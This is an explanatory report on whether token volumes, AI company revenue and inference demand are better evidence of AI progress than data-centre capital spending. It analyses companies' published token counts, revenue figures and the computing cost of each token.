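# Token Volumes, AI Revenue and Inference Demand as Evidence of AI Progress

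## What are usage signals, and why compare them with capital spending?

A usage signal is a measure of AI use that has already taken place. The two that attract the most attention are the number of tokens (small pieces of text or other data) a company's models process in a day or a month, and the revenue the company earns from selling that processing. Google, Microsoft and ByteDance have published token counts, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published revenue figures. Investors, journalists and forecasters read these numbers as evidence of how fast AI is progressing. *Tokens Are Becoming New Standard to Measure Tech Firm's Competitiveness*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, reports that token counts in China are replacing the user numbers relied on in the mobile internet era. User numbers are still cited, but they reflect how widely people have adopted a product, not how heavily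 they use it, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists among the biases of usage measures. For example, someone who asks one question a month counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

Capital spending, or capex, is the money that companies put into long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. People often cite both capital spending and usage as evidence that AI is moving fast, but capital spending is an expectation signal. Companies build data centres based on forecasts, so their spending depends mainly on how much use they think is coming.

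### From a prompt to a bill

A company has to train a model before anyone can use it. Training is the computation that sets the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine how it turns input into output. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for non-specialists by a commission that advises the US Congress, compares training to learning a skill and inference to applying it to a job.

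Suppose a user pastes a 6,000-word document into a chatbot and asks for a 750-word summary. Software first splits the text into tokens. An English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so the document is roughly 8,000 tokens. This ratio is approximate because another model may split the same text differently, other languages have different ratios, and even a capital letter or a space before a word can change the resulting tokens. The 8,000 or so tokens the model reads are input tokens, and the 1,000 or so it writes are output tokens.

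The request then goes to chips in a data centre, which process it in two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store the intermediate results in memory. During decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters and the stored results from memory for each new token. According to calculations by the research group Epoch AI, arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decoding. Many users share the same chips, so each read of the parameters serves many requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a general request as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It puts the average input at around 25,000 tokens for coding agents, which are systems that work through a programming task largely on their own.

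Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the document costs 6.4 cents to read and the summary costs 4 cents to write, for a total of 10.4 cents.

Two other kinds of token, reasoning and cached, can change that cost a good deal. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI counts and bills these tokens as output even though the user may never see them in the answer. On the same price list, 4,000 reasoning tokens would raise the cost of the 10-cent request to about 26 cents without lengthening the summary. Cached tokens lower the cost. If the user asks a second question about the document and the system reuses its earlier processing, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million for those tokens, so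 rereading all 8,000 costs about a sixth of a cent. A headline total that combines every kind of token would count both readings equally.

Millions of such bills, together with subscribers' flat monthly fees, add up to revenue, which companies quote in two ways. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a completed period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, usually by multiplying the latest month by twelve, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who has collected Anthropic's statements. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that its run-rate had passed $47 billion, which by that method implies monthly revenue of about $3.9 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the company's share prospectus that its recognised revenue for the first half of the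 year was $16.28 billion. The two figures are compatible because the run-rate projects a full year from one month, while the recognised revenue is the total for six months.

### From capability to new data centres

Such figures can reflect AI progress through a chain of cause and effect. As a model improves at a task, it eventually becomes good, cheap and reliable enough that people want to use it. Each use occupies chips for a while, and when existing chips are fully used, companies order more, along with the buildings and power to run them. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three economists at the US Federal Reserve, describes a similar sequence for technologies that spread through a whole economy, in which better capability and lower cost come before broad adoption and investment, followed by measurable gains in productivity.

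An observer can take a reading at each link, though some links are much better lit than others.

| Link | Where an observer can read it | What the reading describes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks, the standardised tests of AI models | Performance under test conditions |
| Usefulness | Trials with people doing real work; willingness to pay | Value in particular settings |
| Use | Token throughput; revenue | The past month or quarter |
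| Inference computing | Chips busy serving requests, which companies seldom disclose | The present load |
| New data centres | Capital spending; construction statistics | Expected use over the coming years |

The real process is messier than the table. Data centres also house training, so money spent at the bottom of the chain helps produce the capability at the top. Companies also build before their existing chips are full, sometimes for products that do not exist yet. If they waited, capital spending would be a delayed record of use, and there would be little reason to compare the two.

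Capital spending is a useful statistic partly because listed companies have to report it. Soto and colleagues take it from quarterly filings, as total purchases of property and equipment. But it is an imprecise measure of AI investment, because it includes equipment unrelated to AI and can miss data-centre capacity that a company leases instead of buying. It also combines assets with very different lifespans. Of the $195 billion to $205 billion that Google's parent Alphabet planned to spend in 2026, S&P Global (2026) attributes about 60% to servers and the rest to data centres and networking equipment.

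Companies are not required to report tokens in the same way. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering, detailed its revenue but left out token volumes. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticises this omission because Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token.

### The difference in timing

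Anthropic's filing shows both kinds of signal, because the company buys computing on one timetable and sells it on another. It typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with an airline leasing aircraft, which has to start paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it has passengers to fill them. Some of the commitments run for years, including $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom. A five-year lease signed at the end of 2026, for equipment arriving 12 to 18 months later, would end in 2032 or 2033, so whoever signs it needs a view about demand for AI over that whole period.

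Much of what Anthropic buys is a cloud service, so the capital spending appears in the accounts of the companies that build the data centres. Those companies have to decide even earlier than Anthropic does. Soto and colleagues treat data-centre construction as a leading indicator of expected computing demand because the buildings go up before the computers are installed.

Customers face no comparable constraint. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn found in the filing. Token use in November therefore doesn't commit customers to any use in December. This limits the value of token counts for forecasting, but it also means that each month's figure reflects new decisions to keep using the product.

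Companies can underestimate future demand as well as overestimate it, so their past investment is not a reliable guide to current demand. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, at prices that Strauss and O'Reilly describe as well above those in its long-term contracts. It probably would not have done so if it had ordered enough capacity in advance.

### Why benchmarks are not enough

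Much of the interest in these figures comes from people watching for an AI takeoff, a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress that many of them expect to begin when AI does much of AI research. Benchmarks are the obvious way to watch for one, since they measure the first link in the chain, but they have two well-known problems.

One problem with benchmarks is that models reach the maximum score. This happened quickly with early tests, such as school and bar examinations, and Soto and colleagues describe the same pattern in the expert-level tests that followed. Once the leading models all score near the maximum, a benchmark can't show whether progress is steady or accelerating, which is what people watching for a takeoff want to know. Newer and harder tests help for a while.

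A high score also may not carry over to work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong scores often failed to be reliably useful. These cases can establish that the gap exists, but they show little about how common it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI agent whose code worked but needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The research organisation METR measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete, in hours of a human expert's time. Even this measure shows only what is technically feasible and, as Soto and colleagues point out, leaves open whether using the model is worth the cost.

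One response is to track the economy itself. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators, including output growth, productivity, interest rates, energy consumption and the share of income that goes to capital. The lab deliberately prefers direct economic measures to "leading, speculative indicators". In July 2026 it rated six of the 12 as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found no decisive evidence overall. In an earlier version, called Takeoff Tracker, the lab cautioned that its indicators were consistent with a takeoff but did not prove that one was coming.

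This approach detects progress late, because productivity gains from major technologies have historically trailed investment by years. AI research could be speeding up inside a few companies long before national statistics showed any change. Usage figures rise later than benchmark scores, because somebody has to find the model useful first, but much earlier than national productivity. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* (2025) that, with most of the leading language-model tests saturated, the usage data that Google and others had begun to share was the right thing to look at.

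### The claim

The strongest form of the argument for preferring usage to capital spending is that usage reflects current demand and is hard to sustain unless it provides value, whereas investment reflects expectations about a future that may not arrive. Usage also requires either the customer to pay for each token or the provider to give up chips that it could have put to other work. A company can be wrong about a data centre for years before the mistake becomes plain, and it may have built the data centre partly because its rivals were building. A customer who wastes money on tokens gets the bill within weeks and can usually stop. If usage nevertheless keeps growing month after month at large scale, then a great many people who could have stopped have found the product worth what it costs them.

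On this view, capital spending is indirect evidence, because it is justified only if people end up using what it builds. According to Epoch AI, whether the current buildout is a bubble depends largely on whether there will be enough demand for what companies are building. That demand would appear in usage figures.

In the online discussion *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously*, participants debate whether Anthropic's revenue growth is a reason to expect very powerful AI within a few years. A sceptic brings up the video-call company Zoom and the vaccine maker Moderna, whose growth rates collapsed after a surge. The reply is that the pandemic caused both surges, whereas Anthropic was growing faster than either company at its peak, from a larger base and without a comparable shock, because its products got better. If that is right, an AI company's revenue is fairly direct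 evidence of rising capability, and a forecaster should give it more weight than any announcement of a new data centre.

The main doubt is that a large count may reflect cheap, padded or subsidised tokens. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that the published totals overstate demand because they include tokens from AI summaries that platforms push into search results and from agents repeatedly rereading the same text.

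## How many tokens do AI companies report processing?

In *I/O 2026*, a speech to developers, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reports that Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month in May 2026, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that. These totals cover all of Google's products, from its search engine to its Gemini chatbot. Google also reports a separate figure for its API (application programming interface), which customers' own software uses to send requests to Google's models. In May 2026 the total was about four times the API figure, so a Google token count is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it is.

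Most other organisations publish only one kind of figure, and some publish none. The table shows the main published figures as daily rates, assuming 30-day months and per-minute rates that stay constant throughout the day.

| Series | Date | Figure as reported | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | April 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.3 |
| | May 2025 | 480 trillion a month | 16 |
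| | July 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 33 |
| | October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 |
| | May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 107 |
| Google, API | Q3 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10 |
| | Q4 2025 | 10 billion a minute | 14 |
| | Q1 2026 | over 16 billion a minute | 23 |
| | May 2026 | about 19 billion a minute | 27 |
| | Q2 2026 | about 22 billion a minute | 32 |
| | Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 |
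| Google, internal developer tools | March 2026 | half a trillion a day | 0.5 |
| | May 2026 | over 3 trillion a day | 3 |
| OpenAI, API | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 8.6 |
| | March 2026 | over 15 billion a minute | 22 |
| Microsoft, Foundry APIs | early 2025 | 50 trillion in a month | 1.7 |
| ByteDance, Doubao models | May 2025 | 16.4 trillion a day | 16 |
| | December 2025 | over 50 trillion a day | 50 |
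| China, official national count | June 2025 | over 30 trillion a day | 30 |
| | March 2026 | 140 trillion a day | 140 |
| | June 2026 | over 500 trillion a day | 500 |
| OpenRouter, all models | late 2025 | over 1 trillion a day | 1 |

The dates of these figures are approximate. Google announces its API rate with its quarterly results, about four weeks after the quarter ends, and describes it as what the models process "now", so the rate for the third quarter of 2025 may be from late October. Many of the figures are also minimums, because companies like to announce that they have passed a round number.

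### How fast the totals have grown

Google's token total grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, which Pichai rounds up to seven, after growing about 50-fold the year before. The earlier growth was from a low base, since Google was only beginning to put AI-generated answers at the top of its search results in spring 2024.

The two totals that Google published between May 2025 and May 2026 show that growth was uneven over the year. The total doubled in the first two months, grew by a third in the next three, and grew 2.5-fold in the last seven. Growth over intervals of different lengths can be compared by annualising it, which means raising the growth multiple to the power of 12 divided by the number of months. This gives the growth that a full year at the same pace would bring.

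| Series | Interval | Growth | Annualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May to July 2025 | 2.0-fold in 2 months | 72-fold |
| | July to October 2025 | 1.3-fold in 3 months | 3.1-fold |
| | October 2025 to May 2026 | 2.5-fold in 7 months | 4.7-fold |
| Google, API | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 4.6-fold in 12 months | 4.6-fold |
| OpenAI, API | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.5-fold in about 6 months | 6.3-fold |
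| ByteDance, Doubao models | May to December 2025 | 3.0-fold in 7 months | 6.8-fold |
| China, official count | June 2025 to March 2026 | 4.7-fold in 9 months | 7.8-fold |
| | March to June 2026 | 3.6-fold in 3 months | about 160-fold |

All but two rows show growth of roughly three-fold to eight-fold a year, and those two are far outside that range. Google's 72-fold rate is a poor forecast because annualising a short interval magnifies anything unusual about it, including any error in the dates. If the two Google totals were for months three apart instead of two, the same doubling would annualise to 17-fold.

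Google's token total grew at an annual rate of about 4.1-fold from July 2025 to May 2026, but the rate is nearly seven-fold if the period starts before the early doubling. The lower rate is probably the better guide to future growth, because adding a model to a product that a huge number of people already use can make the token count jump within weeks, but only once for each product. AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google's search engine, was new in the spring of 2025 and, by Pichai's account, passed a billion monthly users within about a year.

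The API series has been steadier. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute in its results for the third quarter of 2025. Pichai's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave the next two quarterly figures as 10 billion and more than 16 billion, and his *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave about 22 billion by July. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) cites Alphabet's results for a figure of nearly 32 billion in October. The quarterly increases were about 43%, 60%, 38% and 40%.

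The last of those percentages is Alphabet's own, and it doesn't quite match the published rates, since a rise from 22 billion to 32 billion is 45%. Rounding is enough to explain the difference. A rise from 22.5 billion to 31.5 billion is exactly 40%, and a company could fairly call those numbers "approximately 22" and "nearly 32". Because of this rounding, a small change in the quarterly growth rate, such as from 38% to 40%, can't show that growth has picked up.

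Token growth on OpenAI's API appears to have accelerated more clearly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* gives OpenAI's October 2025 rate as 6 billion tokens a minute, 20 times the rate two years earlier, or growth of about 4.5-fold a year. OpenAI (2026) put the rate at more than 15 billion in March 2026, when it announced a $122 billion funding round. That is 2.5-fold growth in about six months, or 6.3-fold a year. Three data points are too few to distinguish a lasting change of pace from one strong half-year. Google's API rate rose 2.3-fold over nearly the same months, then grew more slowly in the following quarter.

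### How much of Google's total comes from customers

In May 2026 Google's APIs processed roughly 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 820 trillion in a 30-day month. That was 26% of Google's monthly total of 3.2 quadrillion. The same calculation for October 2025, with 7 billion a minute and a total of 1.3 quadrillion, gives 23%. On these figures, outside developers and businesses accounted for about a quarter of Google's tokens at both dates, and the rest of Google's token volume grew nearly as fast as theirs.

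This estimate depends on the two figures having compatible scopes, which is not certain from Google's wording. The April 2026 rate covers Google's own models "via direct API use by our customers", while the May and July statements refer only to "our model APIs", which could include some use that the April rate excludes. Google also doesn't say whether its per-minute rates are daily averages or rates from busy periods. If they were peak rates, and twice the average, the API share in May would be 13% instead of 26%.

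Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens may or may not include its internal use, but the difference is small. Its internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day in May, after doubling every few weeks. Three trillion a day is only about 3% of the total. If internal use kept doubling at that rate, however, its share would soon have grown, and a later total could depend noticeably on whether Google counts its own engineers' use.

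That leaves about 2.4 quadrillion tokens a month for Google's consumer and office products. AI Overviews, the generated summaries in search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, compared with 900 million for the Gemini app. Spread over 2.5 billion people, 2.4 quadrillion tokens comes to about 950,000 each per month, or 32,000 a day, which is around 24,000 words of English text. People don't read that much from Google's models. Most of the total must be material that models read or write out of the user's sight, such as the web pages behind a summary, even allowing for heavy users and for tokens that represent images, sound and video. This supports the complaint in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* that published totals include a great many tokens no user explicitly asked for. Those tokens may still have been useful, since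 a model has to read ten web pages to summarize them.

Google's most recent total is still the May 2026 figure. In his remarks on the July results, Pichai gave the API rate but no new total. If the API share stayed at about 26%, October's rate of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute would imply a total of around 5.4 quadrillion a month. But the 26% estimate is based on two observations and an assumption about scope, and a change in how Google builds its search summaries could move the real total far from 5.4 quadrillion even if customers' behavior didn't change.

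### Other companies and platforms

Comparisons between Google's and OpenAI's token counts depend heavily on which products are included. PYMNTS compares OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute with Google's 1.3 quadrillion a month. OpenAI's figure works out to about 260 trillion a month, a fifth of Google's, but it covers only the API and excludes ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The two companies' API volumes were close, at 7 billion tokens a minute for Google and 6 billion for OpenAI, and they were still close in the spring of 2026, at more than 16 billion and more than 15 billion. These figures can't be used to compare consumer use because OpenAI has not published a matching count for ChatGPT.

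Microsoft's figure is narrower still, covering Foundry, the service through which its cloud customers build software on AI models. Tomasz Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist, quotes the company's statement that the Foundry APIs had processed over 100 trillion tokens in a quarter, five times as many as a year before, including 50 trillion in the last month. That month's volume was about twice the average of the previous two, so dividing the quarterly figure by three would understate the current rate, giving 33 trillion a month, a third less than the last month's volume. The count excludes Microsoft's own assistants, such as Copilot, to the extent that they don't go through Foundry.

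ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reported that its Doubao models processed 16.4 trillion tokens a day in May 2025 and over 50 trillion a day in December. The May figure is close to Google's total for the same month, which was 480 trillion tokens, or about 16 trillion a day. ByteDance's figure includes both its own apps and its cloud customers, so the closest comparison is with Google's total rather than any company's API rate.

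OpenRouter is an intermediary that passes developers' requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. According to a16z, the venture capital firm that studied its data, OpenRouter grew from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion by mid-2025, and late that year it processed over a trillion a day for a week. That was about an eighth of OpenAI's daily API traffic in October. OpenRouter's data covers many companies' models, which makes it useful for studying how developers use them. But its tokens can't simply be added to the providers' figures to get a world total. If a developer reaches a Google model through OpenRouter, Google's API processes the request, and both companies can count it.

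a16z also gives OpenAI's API traffic for October 2025 as about 8.6 trillion tokens a day. At first sight this confirms the 6 billion a minute that OpenAI announced. However, 6 billion times the 1,440 minutes in a day is 8.64 trillion, so a16z may simply have converted OpenAI's announcement. Token statistics often circulate like this, with one company statement reappearing in different units, and a reader can easily take the repetition for independent evidence.

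Several important companies publish no comparable figures. The most significant omission is Anthropic, whose revenue suggests that it is among the largest processors of paid tokens. Converting that revenue into tokens requires knowing its mix of models, prices and discounts, which it keeps private. Amazon and Meta, both among the biggest builders of AI data centres, also appear not to publish regular token counts.

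### Choosing which number to publish

Each company decides when to publish a token count, what to include and whether to update it. OpenAI gave its two API rates at a developer conference and in a fundraising announcement, both occasions for presenting good news. Google's API rate is much more informative because Google reports it every quarter. People would notice if a company dropped a measure it had published five times in a row, but a company that picks a new measure each time can choose one that rose.

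Google has also reported how many customers pass a fixed threshold of use. In April 2026 Pichai said that 330 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens over the past twelve months, and that 35 of them had passed ten trillion. The count of trillion-token customers was over 375 in May and nearly 500 in July. These counts give some idea of how widely heavy use has spread, which an overall rate cannot do. But they can rise without Google gaining any customers, because the threshold stays fixed while typical use rises. An existing customer that doubles its use from 600 billion tokens a year to 1.2 trillion joins the list. The threshold is also too low to distinguish among the largest users. Pichai said in May that top companies were processing about a trillion tokens a day, and a company using Google's models at that rate would reach the trillion-token threshold in a day.

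The newest disclosure is a cumulative total for a single model. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon, launched on 18 November, had processed 100 trillion tokens by 4 December. That is an average of 6.3 trillion a day, or about 4.3 billion a minute, which is 14% of the October rate for all of Google's models. The current rate is probably higher than the average if customers were still moving to the new model. But the total would reach 200 trillion even if use of the model were falling. It also doesn't show how much of the traffic came from customers who had switched from an older Google model. If most of it did, Google's overall use may have hardly changed.

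None of the headline figures separates input from output tokens or shows how many are cached. The amount of computing per token can also vary widely between companies, so growth within one consistently defined series is safer evidence than a ranking of companies.

### China's count and the world total

China's latest official count of national token use, over 500 trillion a day in June 2026, is hard to reconcile with other figures. It is nearly five times Google's worldwide total for May. It also works out to about 5.8 billion tokens a second, while Exponential View, a newsletter about technology and the economy, has estimated 5 billion a second for all providers worldwide. China's use can't exceed the world's, so the two figures must differ in date or definition, or one of them is wrong.

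Estimates of the world total are rough. In *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, Tunguz estimated 88 trillion tokens a day for 2025, about one billion a second. He assumed 33 trillion each for Google and Microsoft's cloud, 2 trillion each for six smaller cloud companies, and 5 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic. In a footnote, he calls these "estimates from thin air". His Microsoft figure was about 20 times the volume reported for Foundry earlier that year, although Foundry is only part of Microsoft's cloud. He also included no Chinese companies, although China's official count was already over 30 trillion a day in June 2025. The Microsoft figure may be far too high, while leaving out China makes the total too low, and the two errors might roughly cancel.

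Exponential View's estimate of about 5 billion tokens a second fits the spring of 2026 quite well but the summer badly. Google's total for May, OpenAI's API rate for March and China's count for March add up to about 268 trillion tokens a day, or 3.1 billion a second. That would leave 1.9 billion a second for ChatGPT, Anthropic and everyone else, which is plausible. Replacing China's March count with its June count raises the sum to 7.3 billion a second, which exceeds the estimate even without the others. If Exponential View used data from the spring, there would be no contradiction.

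Differences in dates don't explain why China's own count rose from 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to over 500 trillion in June. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the count grew by about two thirds per quarter. At that pace, it would have reached about 234 trillion in June 2026. The remaining 266 trillion or so is two and a half times Google's total daily volume in May.

When a person uses an app that rents a model through a cloud company, the app's owner, the cloud company and the model's developer could each report the same tokens. If China's count adds up these reports, it is too high. But a constant rate of double counting would inflate the March and June figures by the same proportion, leaving the growth rate unchanged. To explain the jump, double counting would have had to become much more common within those three months, for instance because a new group of intermediaries began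 to report.

A broader definition could have a similar effect without any duplication. The June count might have added more companies, models that businesses run on their own servers, or cached tokens. Any of these additions could make the June figure a better measure of total use than the March one, but the increase between the two would no longer measure growth in use.

Most of the rise may be real. Token use in Google's internal developer tools grew six-fold in about two months once programmers handed work over to agents. But that growth was at one company and started from half a trillion tokens a day, while China's count was already 280 times as large when its jump began. ByteDance, which accounted for roughly half of China's tokens in mid-2025, took seven months to triple its own count. A real increase of 360 trillion tokens a day would have to appear in the figures of ByteDance or its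 large rivals, since smaller companies could hardly have processed that many.

At least part of the jump therefore seems more likely to come from a change in what the count includes. Growth estimates would be better if they ended China's series at March 2026 and treated the June figure as the start of a new one. Up to March, the series implies nearly eight-fold growth a year.

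## How much computing does a token represent?

Tokens vary in how much computing they require. Estimates usually start from the rule of thumb that, for each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many separate blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for any one token, so a token takes about 64 billion operations. A model with 3 billion active parameters needs about 6 billion. Two companies could therefore report the same number of tokens while one did more than ten times as much arithmetic as the other.

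The rule can give more than one number for the same model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a design that activates 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, so an output token takes about twice as many operations.

The rule also leaves out attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to the tokens before it. In a standard design, the number of attention operations per token is proportional to the length of the context (all the text the model is taking into account), with the ratio set by the model's internal dimensions. The total number of attention operations needed to read a document therefore grows with the square of its length.

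Epoch AI has calculated how long Kimi K2.6 would take, in theory, to process prompts on one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. An 8,000-token prompt would take about a millisecond, with about 0.7 milliseconds for operations on the parameters and roughly 0.3 for attention. In a 128,000-token prompt, attention would take 16 times as long per token, so each token would take about five times as long overall.

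Newer designs reduce the extra computing that long contexts require. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model needs only 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek's previous model at a context of a million tokens, although it has more active parameters. For V4.1-Flash, lengthening the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the operations per output token by only a quarter, with low-precision operations given less weight. To estimate computing per token, an outsider would therefore need to know a model's design as well as its size and typical context length.

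### Why reading is cheaper than writing

Arithmetic is only part of the cost, because chips also have to fetch data from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time a chip takes to produce one more token for every user it is serving:

time per step = the larger of (*p* × *N* ÷ *B*) and (2 × *N* × *b* ÷ *C*)

*N* is the number of parameters, *p* is the number of bytes each one occupies, *B* is the speed at which the chip reads memory, *b* is the number of users and *C* is the chip's arithmetic speed. The left expression is the time needed to read the parameters, and the right one is the time needed for the arithmetic. Chips can do both at once, so the slower one determines the total time. This version assumes short contexts and a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

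During prefill, thousands of tokens share one reading of the parameters, so the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. During decoding, the chip rereads the parameters at every step, and most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle while the data arrives. A chip's advertised arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can generate tokens. This is the main theme of the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

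Batching, or serving many users at once, spreads the work of reading the parameters across them. But each user's request has its own key-value cache, the stored results of processing the earlier tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this cache to a private notebook that the model rereads in full at every step. Each additional user therefore adds another cache to read.

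In Epoch AI's rack model, the chip time an output token takes depends heavily on how many users are batched together. For requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, reading the parameters a thousand times takes about 868 milliseconds for any number of users above about 100, and less for fewer users because some experts aren't needed. Each user adds about half a millisecond for reading their cache. The model assumes chunked prefill, which uses the arithmetic capacity left idle during decoding to read the next prompts. The rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 869, so an output token takes about six times as much chip time with 100 users. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic becomes the limit and adding users brings no further gain. For prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches its limit at only 130 users.

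Speculative decoding is another way to use the chips' idle arithmetic capacity. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. At a fixed number of users, this can triple the speed of decoding. It doesn't speed up prefill, so the overall gain is 1.6-fold to two-fold. When the main model rejects a proposed token, the output count leaves out the computing used to propose and check it.

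These are theoretical speeds, and real systems fall short of them. Epoch AI's full theoretical model, which includes speculative decoding and a more careful treatment of attention, gives a little over 600,000 output tokens a second. The group compared the model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture, and found that it overestimated speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less in the fastest runs. The group then calibrated the model to the runs. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second, which is still an extrapolation because even the largest run used much less hardware than a full rack.

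The calibrated results also show that token volume depends heavily on which tokens one counts. With 128,000-token prompts instead of 8,000-token ones, the same chips generate 40 times fewer tokens. But each answer comes with 16 times as much input, so the total of input and output falls by less than a factor of three. A company that reported only output would therefore show a much steeper decline than one that reported the total, even though their chips were equally busy.

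Measurements of DeepSeek's models suggest that servers read tokens a little over twice as fast as they write them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports speeds of 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server, a ratio of about 2.3. DeepSeek's own figures for one day in February 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces, are 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens a second, but for 56.3% of the input tokens the system reused processing from earlier requests. If the reused tokens took no time, each server read about 32,200 new tokens a second, and the ratio is 2.2.

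DeepSeek processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens that day. Output accounted for 22% of the tokens and, at the reported speeds, about 58% of the servers' time.

Energy is another way to measure computing, and it doesn't follow the two-operations rule closely. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the electricity that open models used on Nvidia H100 chips. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used 7.3 times as much energy per token as the 1-billion version. The paper describes this as energy rising faster than the number of parameters, but the rule would predict a 70-fold rise. Small models probably leave much of the hardware idle. For the 70-billion model, lengthening prompts from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled energy per token, while increasing the batch size from 32 to 256 cut it by about a quarter.

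### Rereading the same text

Agents make token counts grow much faster than the amount of text involved. In each turn, an agent reads a file or runs a program, then uses the result to decide what to do next. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that the software sends the whole session so far back to the model at every turn, with the newest result added at the end.

Suppose each turn of a session adds 2,000 tokens. After 40 turns, the session contains 80,000 tokens of text. But the model has received 1.64 million tokens in total, because its input was 2,000 tokens at the first turn, 4,000 at the second and so on up to 80,000. Doubling the session to 80 turns doubles the text to 160,000 tokens but raises the total received to 6.48 million, almost four times as many.

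Caching removes most of the work of rereading. In the 40-turn example, 95% of the input would be cached.

Real sessions look similar. The research company SemiAnalysis recorded 393 of its own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a benchmark called AgentX. In these sessions, the median number of turns was 43, and the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, according to the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for serving models (vLLM, 2026). More than 96% of the input could be reused from cache. In an illustrative request in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, the model takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, reads 1,600 new ones and writes 390. A simple total would be about 236,900 tokens, of which fewer than 1% needed a fresh pass through the model. SemiAnalysis only included sessions with at least 20 requests, so these figures describe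 long sessions at one company and probably overstate how much agents reread in general.

Cached tokens still use computing resources. The system has to store the cache and move it to the right chips, and every new token still attends to the old ones. The storage required varies widely between models. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply about 35,000 bytes per token of context, while *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 890 bytes per token for the part of that model's cache that grows with the context.

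The computing behind a token total varies greatly by model, even when the traffic is identical. vLLM replayed the AgentX sessions on Nvidia's GB300 chips and counted every input, output and cached token. At similar response speeds, each chip handled 83,000 tokens a second with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 11,800 with the much larger Kimi K3, so the average Kimi K3 token took about seven times as much chip time.

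Such traffic is now substantial. vLLM cites an OpenAI report that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June 2026. Codex's share would presumably be higher if the total also included cached input.

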